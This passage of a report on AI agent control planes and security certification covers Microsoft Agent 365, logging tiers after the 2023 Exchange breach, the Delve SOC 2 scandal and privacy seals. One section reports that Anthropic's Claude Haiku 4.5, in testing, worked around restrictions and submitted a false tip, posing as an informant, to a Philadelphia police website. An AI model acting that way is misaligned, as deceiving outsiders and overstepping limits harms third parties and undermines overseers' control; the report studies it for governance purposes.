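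A connected Amazon agent still runs on Amazon's computers under Amazon's access rules, and the manual doesn't describe any way to convert those rules into Microsoft's or to send Microsoft's policies to Amazon. Connected agents now receive an Entra Agent ID, which the administrator can revoke. Revoking it should cut an agent off from systems that rely on Entra, but probably not from an Amazon database that accepts only Amazon's credentials.

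To set up the connection, the customer gives Microsoft a key that can list, read, run and delete the customer's Amazon agents. For Google agents, the permissions are to list, read and delete. Neither connection includes permission to pause an agent, although Microsoft said in May that starting and stopping agents would come soon. An administrator who suspects that a billing agent has gone wrong may not want to delete it, since that would also stop legitimate bills and might destroy evidence.

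A thief could do much more damage with a key that can delete agents than with the read-only access that Okta requests. Microsoft has since introduced a way to connect some platforms without storing a long-lived key, which reduces this risk.

Microsoft can't fix all of these gaps alone. According to Cloud Wars, an administrator can delete an outside agent from Agent 365 only if the other platform supports it. Amazon and Google therefore decide much of what Microsoft customers can do to agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms. They have some reason to help, because companies may avoid platforms that their administrators can't supervise, but they also sell competing products.

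### Competition and bundling

Competition seems to have widened coverage. In May 2026, Microsoft's preview of registry sync covered Amazon and Google. Its documentation later listed Salesforce and Databricks too. In November, Microsoft said it was extending Entra identities to agents from 11 outside platforms, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and would finish in December. A company that builds agents on three platforms gets little from a control plane that covers only one, so each seller has reason to cover its rivals' agents. Okta has an especially good reason, because customers who want a registry for only one cloud can get it from that cloud's provider.

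According to Microsoft, agents built with its own tools join Agent 365 automatically, but customers have to connect or adapt other agents. Its partner list shows that agents from Adobe and Achievers are registered and observable but not connected to Work IQ, the service that gives agents information about a company's work. Some of this difference may be unavoidable, because Microsoft knows more about its own software and partners can choose which features to add. But a customer comparing two equally good agents might pick Microsoft's because it is easier to supervise.

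Bundling could weaken the pressure on Microsoft to improve Agent 365. The E7 bundle combines Agent 365 with Microsoft's E5 office and security package, the Copilot assistant and more identity software. Suppose a rival sells a better control plane for $12 per user per month, $3 less than Agent 365 on its own. A customer buying either product separately would choose the rival's. But a customer that has already bought E7 for Copilot gets Agent 365 at no extra cost, so the rival's product has to be worth at least $12 more to it. The rival may lose that customer even though its checks are better, which gives Microsoft less reason to catch up.

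Bundling improves safety at some companies that would never budget for a control plane but will use one that comes with their office software. Basic controls at thousands of these companies might prevent more harm than excellent controls at a few hundred. But the basic controls may never improve, because nobody chose them for their quality.

### When the seller of agents also monitors them

Microsoft sells both AI agents and the software that monitors them. It can charge customers based on how much they use AI, and it promotes Agent 365 as a way to track that spending. If Agent 365 warned that Microsoft's own agent, Cowork, was risky, customers might use Cowork less and Microsoft would lose revenue. The same warning about a rival's agent might bring Microsoft customers.

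Microsoft could benefit from this conflict without hiding anything. It could set a slightly higher warning threshold for its own agents, or show rivals' agents with more gaps in their records. Engineers might do the second by accident if they had better data on Microsoft's products. There is no public evidence that Microsoft's risk ratings favor its own agents, but customers would find it hard to tell if they did.

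An outsider could test for this by building pairs of agents, one with Microsoft's tools and one with Amazon's, that share the same flaw, such as permission to read every employee's mailbox. If Agent 365 consistently rated the Amazon agents as riskier, or took longer to warn about the Microsoft ones, customers would have grounds to worry. The results would need careful interpretation, since Microsoft may see less of what happens on Amazon's platform.

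There are also good reasons for a seller to monitor its own agents, since it knows how they work and can often see more of their activity than an outsider can. The customer's administrators add some independence, because they gain nothing from a Microsoft sale and have a lot to lose if an agent leaks their company's files. This protection depends on what the software shows them, and it is much weaker when an agent harms someone outside the company.

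### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic had to report that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The incidents happened during Anthropic's own tests and internal work, not in a customer's control plane, but they show what can happen when a company monitors its agents and the people at risk are outsiders.

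In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July the model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the model posed as someone who might have information. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage to the investigation. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

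Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and described it as two months, though 81 days passed between the tip and the notification. Better monitoring would have detected the problem sooner, but how soon a company then tells the victim depends more on its willingness to admit a mistake.

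The police weren't Anthropic's customers, so they couldn't threaten to cancel a contract or ask for a better alarm. Anthropic also lost no data or money when the model submitted the form. If the same thing had happened at a company with a control plane, the log might have shown only an agent that visited a public website, filled in a form and completed its task.

Anthropic eventually investigated, told the police and published its findings, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Concern for its reputation may have helped, as may a sincere interest in safety. The company called the overall impact minimal, but outsiders had to rely on the company responsible for the incidents to discover them and judge how serious they were.

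Existing products could prevent some accidents of this kind. A company could use Microsoft's network controls to limit an agent to a list of approved websites, or perhaps use a Greenlight rule to stop it from submitting forms to public agencies. But strict rules also make an agent less useful. A research agent that can visit only 50 sites will miss a lot. The company bears that loss while strangers get much of the benefit, so many customers will probably choose looser settings than the strangers would want.

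The registry wouldn't have helped the police much either, because a company's list of agents is normally private. An outsider who receives a strange message can't look up which agent sent it or whom to call. If agents signed their requests and a public directory listed a contact for each signature, the police could have traced the tip in July. Companies that buy control planes have little reason to pay for such a directory, since its main users would be people with complaints about those companies' agents.

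## Security sold as an upgrade: Microsoft's cloud logs and the 2023 email breach

The buyer of a control plane can monitor only what its license covers, so the seller's pricing partly determines which customers can see a problem. Microsoft sold email security this way long before it sold control planes. In early 2023, customers who wanted a log of who had opened which messages had to buy a higher tier. That summer, the US State Department, which had paid for the log, discovered that spies were reading its email. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought it.

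The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

### How the State Department noticed

When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail server lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. A group of hackers tied to the Chinese government had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made the servers accept it for business and government accounts too, so the hackers could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They opened mailboxes belonging to 22 organizations and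 503 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department's license included the log, called MailItemsAccessed. The department's security staff had used it to write their own alerts for programs that opened mailboxes in unusual ways. One alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times on 16 June 2023. It had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft then found the other 21 organizations.

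Those organizations could not have seen the same evidence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) re-enacted the theft and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log. But Microsoft had not collected this log for customers on cheaper licenses. Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, and later supplied records showing that they first got in on 6 June. Commerce couldn't check this itself, because its log started only when Microsoft switched it on after the breach. Britain's cybersecurity agency had the same trouble verifying what Microsoft said about British victims.

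Having the log was not enough, however. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed it in detail, and the State Department's team had three years' experience with this kind of problem. Even with the log, most of the 22 organizations would probably have missed the hackers, though they could have looked back through it once somebody warned them.

The State Department's purchase also protected organizations that had not paid. Suppose each victim with the log has a 10% chance of noticing an attack, independently of the others. The chance that anybody notices is then 10% if only one victim has the log and about 90% (1 − 0.9²²) if all 22 have it. A customer deciding whether to buy the log has little reason to count the benefit to the other 21, so too few will buy it.

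### What the Board blamed

The Board blamed the breach on a series of avoidable errors; the price of the log did not let the hackers in. Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for keys that were too old. Other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, records many of the tokens it issues, so it can recognize a forged one. Microsoft also lacked the logs to work out how the hackers had stolen its key.

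In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a file created by a software crash. It soon realized that it had no evidence of such a file but did not correct the statement until March 2024. In the meantime, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found the cause and fixed it.

The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. It wanted Microsoft's leaders to keep financial considerations from undermining security, but it did not trace any particular error to the pursuit of profit. The decision to stop replacing keys does suggest how commercial pressure might work, because customers notice an outage within minutes, while an old key can stay in use for years without anyone complaining.

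The Board said that charging extra for detailed security logs "should stop". It also said that cloud companies should record all access to customers' business data, including their own access, and give customers at least six months of these records for free.

In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024), his testimony to Congress, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. He said Microsoft was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it, had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, and would tie part of its top executives' pay to security goals. Board member Joyce (2024), commenting on the review in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, also credits Microsoft with significant effort.

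The pay rule may last longer than a promise because it changes what executives stand to lose. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in 2024 to choose security when it conflicted with other priorities. Bill Gates had told employees much the same in 2002, and the Board concluded that the company had since drifted away from that principle.

### How the log became standard

Congress had asked about the tiers two years before the breach, after Russian spies got into US agencies in the SolarWinds hack. In *Questions for Brad Smith* (2021), Microsoft explained that its basic service for government recorded more than 400 kinds of events. The paid version added only two, for when users opened and sent email. Microsoft offered federal customers a one-year free trial. A trial that began in spring 2021 would have ended about a year before the hackers arrived.

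Microsoft announced a permanent change in July 2023, days after it disclosed the breach. CISA had already complained about the charges, but Microsoft did not say it was responding to CISA, according to Redmond Magazine's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023). The timing strongly suggests that the breach and the government's complaints played a part. In February 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get the fuller logs regardless of their license.

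| | Standard tier | Extra in the paid tier |
|---|---|---|
| Federal customers, 2021 | More than 400 kinds of event, kept for 90 days | Email opened and sent; main records kept for a year |
| Federal customers, from February 2024 | Fuller logs, including email opened and sent, kept for 180 days | Longer storage, automated insights, faster access to the data |

The government had unusual leverage because it was a major customer and could also hold hearings and publish an investigation. Even so, it took two serious breaches for the government to get a log that Microsoft was already producing for customers who paid for it.

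### Why a seller might hold back a cheap feature

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company has 100 customers. A detailed log is worth $50,000 a year to 20 of them and $5,000 to the other 80, and costs the company $1,000 per customer to provide. If the company charges $50,000, only the first 20 buy the log and the profit is $980,000. If it charges $5,000, everyone buys the log, but the profit is only $400,000. The company therefore chooses the higher price, which leaves 80 customers without a log that is worth five times what it costs to provide.

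Anderson's 2001 paper on the economics of information security, *Why Information Security is Hard*, describes the same logic in railways. The French economist Jules Dupuit observed in 1849 that third-class carriages had no roofs, although roofs were cheap. The railways left them off to stop passengers who could afford second class from traveling third.

Microsoft could evidently afford to store the email log for standard-tier customers, since it later included the log in that tier and doubled the storage period. But the log is very large, so storage costs may explain part of the earlier pricing.

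Security differs from train seats because customers buy the upgrade partly out of fear of flaws in the seller's own product. They have more reason to pay for better logs after a breach of Exchange Online, and would have less if the basic service were safer. Microsoft has no reason to want a breach, since it also loses from one, as the hearing showed, but the extra revenue makes it less eager to improve the basic service. Microsoft does its own monitoring for customers on that service and warns them about attacks by foreign governments, but in 2023 it missed the hackers until the State Department called.

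### Products that nobody can judge

Buyers could push sellers to improve security if they could tell good security from bad. Anderson explains why this is hard with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Half the cars are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers realize only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. A company that spends more to make its product secure has the same problem if customers can't see the difference. Anderson adds that managers often buy from a famous supplier even when they know the product is poor, because nobody will fire them for it.

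Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, thinks this overestimates sellers, who don't know how good their products are either. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it wouldn't prove that it does, since the next burglar may look for a different gap. Without better evidence, Grigg argues, companies copy one another's "best practices", which protect them from blame whether or not they improve security.

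The two explanations suggest different remedies. A warranty or liability could make sellers act if they know which products are bad, but if they don't know, someone has to find out which ones are. Agent registries seem closer to Grigg's description, because ClawHub's operators could report how often their scanners disagreed but not how much malware every scanner had missed.

### Independent tests

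MITRE, an American research organization, has run the best-known public tests of security software since 2018. Its staff re-enact a real hacking group's methods, step by step, on computers protected by each company's product. They record whether the product detected each step and whether it flagged the step as malicious. In some rounds they also test whether it blocks the attack.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) analyzed four rounds of these tests in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, covering 37 companies and about 16,400 detection results. The products generally detected more in later rounds. The weakest, from the Korean company AhnLab, detected 52% of the steps in one round and 76% in the next. Public comparison may have pushed companies to improve, but each round used different attacks, and there was no comparison group of untested products.

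Products that detected an attack did not always stop it. In nine blocking tests, the share of products that stopped the attack ranged from 53% to 95.5%. Some products could detect the whole chain of events but responded only after the attacker had done something harmful, or not at all.

Companies made misleading claims despite the results. CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection across the 20 steps of one test. Those steps contained 174 smaller ones, and CrowdStrike's product raised an alarm for only 64 of them, or 37%. It recorded another 88 without raising an alarm and missed the other 22. In a later round, according to Techzine, CrowdStrike and Microsoft both reported 100% by counting steps that their products had merely detected.

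MITRE does not rank the products, and many security staff struggle to interpret the results, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. The 2025 round was more realistic and checked for false alarms, and three products blocked harmless activity. But only 11 companies took part, down from 19 the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had advertised its earlier ranking, was among those that withdrew. The companies said the tests took too many resources, which may be true. Still, a test can't discipline a company that is free to leave when the test gets harder.

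A good test can also pass some bad products. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experiment on how people choose AI products, uses a simulated market in which some bad products score well in outside testing. Suppose half the products are bad, and all the good ones and 40% of the bad ones get a high score. A buyer who insists on a high score still has a 29% chance of getting a bad product. That is much better than the 50% chance from picking at random, but a buyer who takes the score as a guarantee may stop being careful.

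The results also depend on who pays the tester. Anderson contrasts an early American scheme, in which the government tested products it would rely on itself, with the later Common Criteria, under which the seller pays a licensed laboratory. Sellers could look for the most lenient laboratory. The threat of losing its license should have kept a laboratory honest, but Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found none of the evaluations satisfactory. Disputed cases are probably worse than average, but they are still a warning for Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators, who would depend on the same threat. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certified products, describes the same conflict of interest more than two decades later.

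### What the profits pay for

Companies that sell security also do research that benefits people who never pay them. Smith told Congress that Microsoft tracked more than 300 groups of government-backed hackers and published much of what it learned. It had found Chinese hackers inside critical infrastructure in the United States and Guam, and told the government and the public. Smith did not say how much of this work was funded by revenue from the higher tiers, but the work is expensive, and a company with no security revenue would have less reason to do it.

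Security companies also look for flaws in one another's products, as they did with ClawHub's malicious skills. After Microsoft described the 2023 breach, the cloud security company Wiz examined it independently and concluded that the stolen key could have given access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported. Wiz had a commercial interest in attracting attention, but customers learned something important that Microsoft had not told them.

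This is a good argument for letting companies charge for security, but a weaker one for letting them charge for the basic record of what happened. Microsoft still sells longer storage and better analysis. Customers can also hire someone else to analyze their logs, but only if the provider kept them.

### What comes as standard for agents

Microsoft sells its agent products in a similar way. It includes the list of agents as standard and charges extra for the access controls. A company that doesn't pay extra may therefore know that it has an invoice agent but be unable to use those controls to keep the agent out of the payroll files.

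The email log that Microsoft now includes as standard should help identify agents that read email through their own accounts, since the State Department used it to identify every program that opened its mailboxes. But the log covers only email, and an agent might do more damage in a payment system or a customer database. The Board's proposed rule would cover all access to business data in the cloud, by people or programs.

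How long the provider keeps the records also matters. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip. If a company that keeps logs for 90 days took ten days longer than that to start investigating a similar incident, the record would already be gone.

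## Certificates bought by the companies they certify: Delve, SOC 2 and privacy seals

A company that gives its data to a software supplier can rarely inspect the supplier's computers, so it asks for an auditor's report, which in the United States is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The supplier chooses the auditor and pays for the report. Buyers of AI agents already depend on such documents, since far more of the agents in the AI Agent Index had a compliance standard than had published safety results.

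### What a SOC 2 report contains

A SOC 2 report covers a supplier's controls, which are the measures it says it takes to protect data, such as encrypting every laptop. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and only a licensed accounting firm may sign the report. The supplier describes its systems and lists its controls. The auditor decides how to test each control, examines the evidence, and writes up the results and an overall opinion. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

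For example, an auditor might pick 25 of the people a supplier hired last year and check that each completed security training. The auditor doesn't normally try to break into the supplier's systems.

No law requires a SOC 2 report, but a supplier without one may lose a contract with a large company or a government (Inc., 2026). Firms that help suppliers get the report advertise it as a sales tool. One of them, Scytale, put up billboards during New York's Tech Week to warn startups that a potential customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*).

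Scytale's competitors include Delve, which two MIT dropouts founded in 2023. These firms sell software that collects evidence and supplies template policies, and they often introduce the customer to an auditor. Delve promised that its AI would cut the work from months to days. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers.

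### The leaked drafts

In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that the company had publicly exposed a spreadsheet linking to their confidential draft reports. On 19 March 2026, a group who say they work for Delve's clients published an analysis of the files, *Delve*, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026).

Of the 494 draft SOC 2 reports in the files, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices and 492 contained the same grammatical mistake. Some drafts included the auditor's tests, results and favorable opinion before the client had described its company or signed anything. DeepDelver concludes that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that the auditors signed them without real checks.

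The shared sentences are weak evidence by themselves. Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, points out in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that every compliance platform uses policy templates and that companies using the same cloud services will have similar controls.

Identical test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 drafts stated that the auditor couldn't test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left, and that there had been no significant changes to key staff roles. Even if each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers in the period, which seems generous, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 600,000, assuming the companies were independent.

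The results could still have been placeholders that the auditors were supposed to replace after doing their own tests, so it matters a lot whether the signed reports differed from the drafts. DeepDelver says they did not, and that the drafts already carried an audit firm's license number so that the firm could sign without changing anything. An investigator with the drafts, the signed reports and the auditors' working papers could find out fairly quickly.

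DeepDelver also accuses Delve of supplying fake evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. One of the group's companies could publish a page of its security measures before doing any work. The page listed a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system, but the company never had one.

### Delve's reply and what followed

Kaushik had told customers in December that the claims were false and that their audit reports were valid. On 20 March, Delve denied issuing fake reports and said that independent, licensed auditors were solely responsible for the final versions, according to TechInformed. "We have never signed an audit report," the company said in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026). That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the main accusation that Delve wrote the reports and other people signed them.

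Four days later, Delve offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests. In a later statement, Kaushik apologized and said Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. It had removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik also said an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretenses, stolen internal data and used the data in a smear campaign.

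Even if the documents were stolen, that wouldn't make them false. Kaushik alleges that the posts contain fabricated claims and data taken out of context, but describes the spreadsheet as Delve's own, so the existence of the drafts is not really in dispute. The remaining disputes are over who wrote the conclusions, what the auditors did before signing, and whether Delve intended to deceive anyone.

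In early April the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar said the two had parted ways, according to Infinity Compliance. The removal shows that an investor with a reputation to protect wanted some distance from Delve, but Y Combinator didn't publish any findings.

No court or regulator seems to have ruled on whether Delve faked reports. A class action in Texas accuses the company of fabricating at least 494 reports, the same number that DeepDelver analyzed, so the suit isn't independent confirmation. None of the defendants had been found liable when ComplianceHub.wiki (2026) described the case in April.

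### LiteLLM and the limits of a valid certificate

On 24 March, five days after DeepDelver's post, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and the keys to cloud accounts. LiteLLM, one of Delve's customers, is an AI gateway, which lets developers reach more than 100 AI models through a single interface. The package registry PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM (2026). At the end of that month, developers were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. That rate would mean about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, although many of those would have been of older, safe versions.

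LiteLLM said on its website at the time that it had SOC 2 Type 2 certification and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* names LiteLLM as one of the companies that got their certifications through Delve.

LiteLLM traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that it ran automatically when preparing new releases. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the fake certificate let the malware in. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM made the damage worse by storing long-lived release passwords where the scanner could reach them and by not locking Trivy to a specific version.

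A careful auditor might have criticized both practices, but even an honest SOC 2 report wouldn't have ruled out the attack. The report covers a past period, and the attack on Trivy came only five days before the one on LiteLLM. The auditor tests samples of evidence and offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. The company also chooses which systems the report covers, so it could get a valid report on its paid cloud service while leaving out a free download that reaches far more people. LiteLLM said the attack didn't affect its cloud service.

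LiteLLM dropped Delve, rebuilt its release system and hired Vanta, a rival platform. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces that an independent auditor has validated the results. But Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Contained* that on 21 October attackers got into the release system again and published another version that stole credentials, though this time they had to defeat several independent controls. The second attack makes it harder to blame Delve for everything. It is unclear whether the new SOC 2 report came before or after this attack.

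A second Delve customer, Context AI, had a security incident that spring, which led to a data breach at the web hosting company Vercel. But with more than 1,000 customers, Delve would probably have had a few with serious incidents even if every report had been sound. A useful comparison would require the incident rate among similar companies that used other platforms.

A bad certificate doesn't prove bad security either. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), a statement from another customer, says that its controls exist independently of Delve and that the only doubt is whether Delve verified them properly. The same could easily be true of many of Delve's customers, but the companies buying from them had no way to tell which ones.

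The March attack harmed people who had never heard of LiteLLM. Mercor, a startup that provides training data to AI companies, confirmed a major breach connected to the attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A proposed class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people alleges that the exposed data included Social Security numbers. Mercor's contractors didn't choose LiteLLM or its auditor, and nobody had asked them whether a SOC 2 report was good enough.

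The Texas suit names Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve. If the claim against Delve succeeds, compliance platforms could owe damages to people several steps removed from them, which would considerably increase the platforms' share of losses. ComplianceHub.wiki notes that Mercor was not a Delve customer, and the suit will test whether that matters legally.

### Why strict auditors struggle to find customers

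Suppose, with invented numbers, that a SOC 2 report would bring a startup $100,000 in profit from new customers. A lax auditor charges $6,000 and passes everyone, so the startup expects to gain $94,000. A strict auditor charges $25,000 and passes 80% of applicants, so the startup expects to gain only $55,000. The startup would prefer the strict auditor only if that auditor's report brought in more than about $149,000 in profit. But if buyers treat all SOC 2 reports alike, the strict auditor's report brings in the same $100,000.

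The startup might also value a strict audit as a way to find its own weaknesses, but it can get much of that benefit from a private penetration test without showing customers the results.

Price competition in this market can be intense. One of DeepDelver's companies negotiated Delve's price down from $15,000 to $6,000 by mentioning a competitor, and Delve added ISO 27001 certification and a penetration test to the deal. DeepDelver admits they should have been suspicious, but they wanted to get the job done and move on.

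The buyer's staff often have little reason to read the report closely. Finding a problem would delay a purchase that colleagues want, and after a breach they can use even an unread report to show that the company followed normal practice. Grigg makes the same point about "best practices" that protect people from blame. In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) similarly criticizes how weak the chain of trust behind these reports can become under pressure.

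Not every buyer behaves this way. DeepDelver reports that quite a few large companies never looked at the report, but others asked detailed questions that the supplier couldn't answer honestly, and it lost several deals as a result. Buyers may also become more careful if they fear being blamed themselves. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may face liability for having relied on flawed certifications.

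Auditors can lose their licenses, and the AICPA expects them to be independent in fact and in appearance. But a compliance platform can weaken an auditor's independence by supplying a large share of the auditor's work. An auditor who fails a client normally risks one fee. If a platform sends the auditor 500 clients at $2,000 each, a reputation for strictness could cost the auditor $1 million a year. DeepDelver claims that two firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months, which would have made those firms very dependent on Delve. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested one possible remedy, which is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

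### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

The Delve files show what some reports looked like, but they don't show whether the certified companies were worse than others. Better evidence on that question comes from privacy seals, which are badges that websites pay for to show that they handle personal data responsibly. TRUSTe was the best-known seller. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites that had TRUSTe's seal with those that did not.

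Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited and tested websites. The software downloaded programs to check for spyware and entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed. Edelman matched these ratings to TRUSTe's list of certified sites in early 2006, in a sample of more than half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among the others.

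One might suspect that this merely reflects the kind of site that needs a seal. A shop that collects email addresses has more opportunity to send junk mail than a page about birdwatching. But the difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A better objection is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were measuring different things. TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned a site's privacy policy, and a site can send a lot of junk mail without breaking its own policy. That is a fair defense of TRUSTe's staff, but not much comfort to a visitor who took the seal to mean that the site was safe. (Edelman was also an adviser to SiteAdvisor, although the ratings came from automated tests.)

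Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer disproportionately attracts the people it would be best to keep out. A famous retailer that customers already trust gains little from a seal, but an unknown site that installs spyware gains a lot. The spyware site won't apply if it expects to fail a careful check, but if the checks are weak, it pays the fee and gets the seal.

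By these percentages, an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to have the seal as a trustworthy one. TRUSTe would have had to refuse another 55% of the untrustworthy sites it certified to make its members as trustworthy as other sites. So a certifier can do some real checking and still certify a worse group than average, if its seal attracts enough bad applicants. But Edelman found that sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was harder to get, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

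An agent registry that sold a "verified" badge after a light check could run into the same problem. A large software company can sell its agent without the badge, while an unknown publisher with something to hide may be eager to pay for it. The registry could check for this by testing a random sample of agents with and without the badge, as Edelman did with websites, but it would have a reason not to publish the results if the badged agents did badly.

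### Rechecks that never happened

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked certified companies every year. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and early 2013. TRUSTe said that these were fewer than 10% of the checks due. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled and agreed to pay $200,000.

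Skipping a recheck saves the certifier money, and the client is unlikely to complain. Website visitors might object, but they can't tell it was skipped. TRUSTe's settlement works out at less than $200 per skipped check, which may be no more than each check would have cost. The payment was therefore a weak deterrent, though the bad publicity and the FTC's continuing supervision probably mattered more to TRUSTe.

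Unlike customers, the FTC could demand TRUSTe's internal records and count the missing checks. But it acted only after the practice had gone on for years, and it acted because TRUSTe had made a specific public promise. A certifier that promised less would have been harder to charge with deception.

### Who did the exposing

Defenders of private certification can reply that the market punished Delve much faster than the FTC punished TRUSTe. On 30 March, 11 days after DeepDelver's post, LiteLLM announced that it would leave Delve, and Y Combinator had cut its ties by early April. TechCrunch reported that Lovable, which Delve used to mention in sales calls, was no longer a customer either. These losses give other platforms a reason to keep their auditors honest.

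This is a real deterrent, but it takes effect only after somebody exposes the problem. LiteLLM's new platform is also in a market where companies pay for their own audits. Customers had good reason to leave Delve once its reputation put buyers off, but they would have had much less reason to leave a lax certifier that buyers still trusted.

The auditors and customers were best placed to notice the problems earlier, but both had reasons to keep quiet. The auditors earned fees from the reports, and the customers used them to win contracts. One DeepDelver writer describes sending a buyer false answers about security and saying nothing because their company wanted the deal. The writers began investigating together only after the December leak, when some were already unhappy with the product.

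Nobody is known to have paid DeepDelver to expose Delve. Development Corporate (2026) describes DeepDelver as a sales prospect, while Kaushik suspects an attacker. In each account, the exposure depended on confidential files getting out. The discovery of the LiteLLM malware was also partly luck. A bug in the malware crashed a computer, and a company called FutureSearch noticed and reported the malware to PyPI.

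Rival platforms have a commercial reason to publicize a scandal. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026), a fierce attack on Delve, opens with a discount offer for Delve's competitor Drata. But rivals gain most by presenting Delve as an exception. They would gain much less from showing that buyers can't tell a good SOC 2 report from a bad one, since they also sell help with SOC 2 reports. An insurer that had to pay for breaches would have a stronger reason to find out which reports are good.

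Security companies could check ClawHub because anyone could download its skills. But SOC 2 reports are normally confidential, and each buyer sees only the ones its own suppliers send. A buyer who read a single Delve report in full might have noticed some odd grammar, but not that hundreds of other companies had the same test results. If auditors had to file their reports with a professional body or a regulator, that organization could search them all for repeated conclusions, much as DeepDelver did, without waiting for a leak.

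## Changing who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and its use for AI

Delve's customers paid for their own audits, and websites paid TRUSTe for their seals. Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, bought pollution audits in a similar way until four economists changed the arrangement for about half of them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this two-year experiment, which the economists ran with the state's pollution regulator. Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about the effects of companies paying their own auditors than a scandal at one company.

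### What a cheap audit was worth

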